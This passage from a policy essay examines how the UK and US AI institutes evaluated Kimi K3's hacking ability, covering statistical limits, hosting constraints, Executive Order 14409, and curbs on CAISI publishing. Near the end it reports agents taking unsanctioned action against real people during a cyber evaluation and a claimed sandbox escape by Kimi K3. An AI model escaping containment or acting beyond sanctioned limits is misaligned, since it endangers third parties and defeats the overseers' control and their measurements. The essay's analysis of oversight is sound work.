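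The comparison with the best models is somewhat more reliable. If two models had the same true success rate, a split at least as uneven as seven successes to one would occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as six to one about 6% of the time. The average step reached is more informative than the number of completions because it uses every attempt. One of Kimi K3's ten attempts reached step 32 and its average was 17, so the other nine averaged about 15. That is still higher than GLM-5.2's average of 11, so Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 does not depend on a single attempt. However, the institutes give no margin of error for these averages.

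On ExploitBench, the difference between none and 20 fully completed tasks is far too large to be chance. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. By Wang's rule of thumb for pass-or-fail tests, two models with scores like these would need to differ by almost 14 points on 41 tasks to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. Partial credit probably makes the required margin smaller, but the network test is stronger evidence that Kimi K3 is ahead.

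The network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It was built with a route for the attacker, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own when somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

### What the institutes had to leave out

UK AISI and CAISI say they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, but they don't explain how the hosting limited their testing. Before the weights were released, the institutes presumably had to send their prompts to servers someone else controlled, which would have been a reason to hold back private test items.

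As a result, Kimi K3's position on CAISI's cyber scale is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models were placed using more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. If Kimi K3 is unusually weak at developing exploits, the scale understates its general cyber ability. Kimi K3's wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but an interval based on one benchmark can't show how well the model would do other kinds of work.

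The assessment was also narrower than the one NIST published for Kimi K2 Thinking. It covered only cyber capabilities, which makes the results easy to overinterpret. The Decoder sees some support in them for the US government's allegation that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs might be strong in general but weak at hacking. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot AI had put less effort into hacking skills. The institutes also did not test general ability, so the contrast between general ability and hacking skill depends on other evaluators' scores.

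The public release of the weights should have made a fuller test easier. In July, UK AISI said it intended to give Kimi K3 the same tests it had given GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, including its collection of short hacking tasks. It does not appear to have published the results by late November 2026. The institutes updated their joint report on 12 August, but they still describe it as preliminary and still base their estimate of overall cyber ability on one benchmark.

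### What has to be ready before a model arrives

An institute can evaluate a new model in a week only if it has done most of the work beforehand. Access usually takes the longest to arrange, because the developer has to agree to it. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow government evaluators to test models before and after public release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

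OpenAI and Anthropic already had relationships with CAISI dating back to the Biden administration. An institute with access before release can find a faulty connection or a broken tool while the developer's engineers can still help, and it may have results on the day of release. Evaluation of Kimi K3 apparently began only with its public release.

The UK institute also depends on voluntary access. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is good evidence that the UK institute gets useful access to American models, but weaker evidence about CAISI's work, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately or made them in classified tests. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding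 to share research and testing, which made a joint assessment easier to arrange.

The tests also have to exist already. Experts had built *The Last Ones* and UK AISI had run it on many models before Kimi K3 came out, so the institutes knew what a good result looked like. Building a new test takes much longer than running an existing one. Scale AI and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, and their first benchmark, the chemistry test DualChem, came out in October 2026. On that timeline, an institute that commissioned such a test only after a worrying model appeared would get it about 20 months late. Once the 600 questions were ready, Scale could run them on roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop. The models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%, so better models can still score higher.

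Reusable software such as Inspect and stopping tools such as optstop also save time, but neither helps much if the host limits how fast the model can work. Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each could use a billion tokens. If the host allowed two million tokens a minute, the institute could finish in a little over eight hours, provided it had enough copies of the simulated network to run the attempts at the same time. At 100,000 tokens a minute, the attempts would take almost seven days, leaving no time in a one-week assessment to rerun those that failed for technical reasons or to read the transcripts.

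That reading also takes staff, and the two institutes differ greatly in size. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one eighth of the UK institute's budget. The two funding ratios differ slightly, perhaps because they are based on different items or different years. On either figure, the US develops most of the leading models but has a much smaller institute for testing them than the UK.

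### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the US government began to set up a separate process for the models with the most advanced cyber abilities. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave several departments 60 days to create a classified way of benchmarking those abilities and a voluntary framework for developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as one of a series on AI and cybersecurity, and notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

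The process has four steps.

1. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's cyber abilities with the classified benchmark. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
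4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government's access could begin as early as 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five and still comply with the order. The institutes' experience with Kimi K3 suggests that an evaluator might finish little in five days.

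The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, has only a consulting role through the Secretary of Commerce. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The order calls for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't require the government to publish any.

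The White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Talks on the next steps were then under way. Participation remains voluntary, and under the order, the relevant section cannot be used to create a licence or a compulsory check before release.

The government can still stop a model by other means. Transformer reports that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. An institute can produce results quickly without affecting what the government does.

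A single classified benchmark should make US assessments more consistent with each other, because every participating developer's model would be tested on the same tasks and against the same threshold. But outside evaluators couldn't repeat the test, so they couldn't find mistakes by trying to reproduce the results. About 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro turned out to be broken, and outsiders could help establish this because they could read the public tasks. A classified benchmark could have as many broken tasks without anyone outside noticing.

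The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch errors. The order also sets no public criteria for trusted partners. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

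The proposal would keep the advanced hacking tasks secret, so the risk that publishing them could teach attackers and later models is not a reason to reject it. Delay is a stronger objection, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that another assessor would take time and money. The research centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark's tasks and grading before any model arrives. They would then need to recheck only borderline results during the 30 days.

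### What the US institute still publishes

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI early in Trump's second term, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a further executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its stated role has changed less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

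Its freedom to publish has been in doubt since June. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The institute kept testing models internally. Officials also had it remove the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though the removal doesn't mean the agreements ended. These details come from unnamed sources, but later reporting supports the claim that publication stopped. In August members of Congress asked why the public reports had stopped, and in November Associated Press wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

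That description is too broad. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, more than a month after the instruction. The institute has also kept publishing guidance. In October it issued practices for handling incidents during tests, with the NSA and CISA. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means how much a system adds to what a person could do without it. The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to assessments of individual models, and at least one of those was still published. Nobody appears to have publicly explained why. It may have helped that the model was Chinese and that a British institute shared the work.

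The institute has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let officials alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think it could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published assessments, outsiders would have little way to tell whether findings had been altered or muted.

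### Objections and replies

The institutes called the Kimi K3 results preliminary and drew a limited conclusion from them, which is their best defence against the obvious complaint that a one-week assessment rests on too little evidence. A government can learn whether an open-weight model has caught up with the best closed ones from 0 completed tasks against 20, and would gain little by waiting three months for a more precise figure. But ten attempts and 41 tasks can't support a claim that a model is safe. A preliminary label also means less if no fuller report follows, because people will go on citing the first one.

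Selective publication is harder to defend. CAISI has published assessments of the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, although its agreements are with American developers. Readers can see how far Chinese models lag behind but learn much less about what the institute found in the American ones. Since the US government has an interest in showing that American companies lead, this pattern would make readers suspicious even if every published figure were correct.

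Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's permission, but an institute sees an unreleased American model only because the company has agreed to share it. The findings may also contain trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses. These are good reasons for withholding details, but not for hiding that a test took place. After a model's release, the institute could at least publish which version it tested, the dates, the subjects covered and whether it finished the tests it had planned. This information wouldn't help an attacker, and it would show outsiders which models had been tested only lightly.

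Because access is voluntary, a developer unhappy with an institute's findings could offer less testing time for its next model, or a version with its safeguards still on. Transformer points out that no AI company or government body has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The voluntary system has still produced dozens of evaluations, and OpenAI has urged the government to preserve CAISI and give it more support. But a company may value a test that reassures customers without wanting one that could delay a launch. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment no matter who ran it.

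Developers limit access partly to protect confidential information, and technology could remove that reason. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, to develop ways of evaluating systems while keeping data confidential. These methods could reassure companies worried about exposing their model weights and institutes worried about exposing their test items, but they would not help with a company that prefers not to be tested.

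The tests can cause harm because institutes give capable agents hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports a private research firm's claim that Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment that UK AISI had developed. An escape can also spoil the measurement by giving the model a way to cheat.

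The US government responded in October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, notifying the government, and confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work. These steps are sensible, but they are meant for developers, and they take time. An institute that has seven days for an assessment and must stop for two to check containment loses more than a quarter of its time. It can reduce that risk by trying to break out of its own test environment before the next model arrives, when a delay does much less harm.
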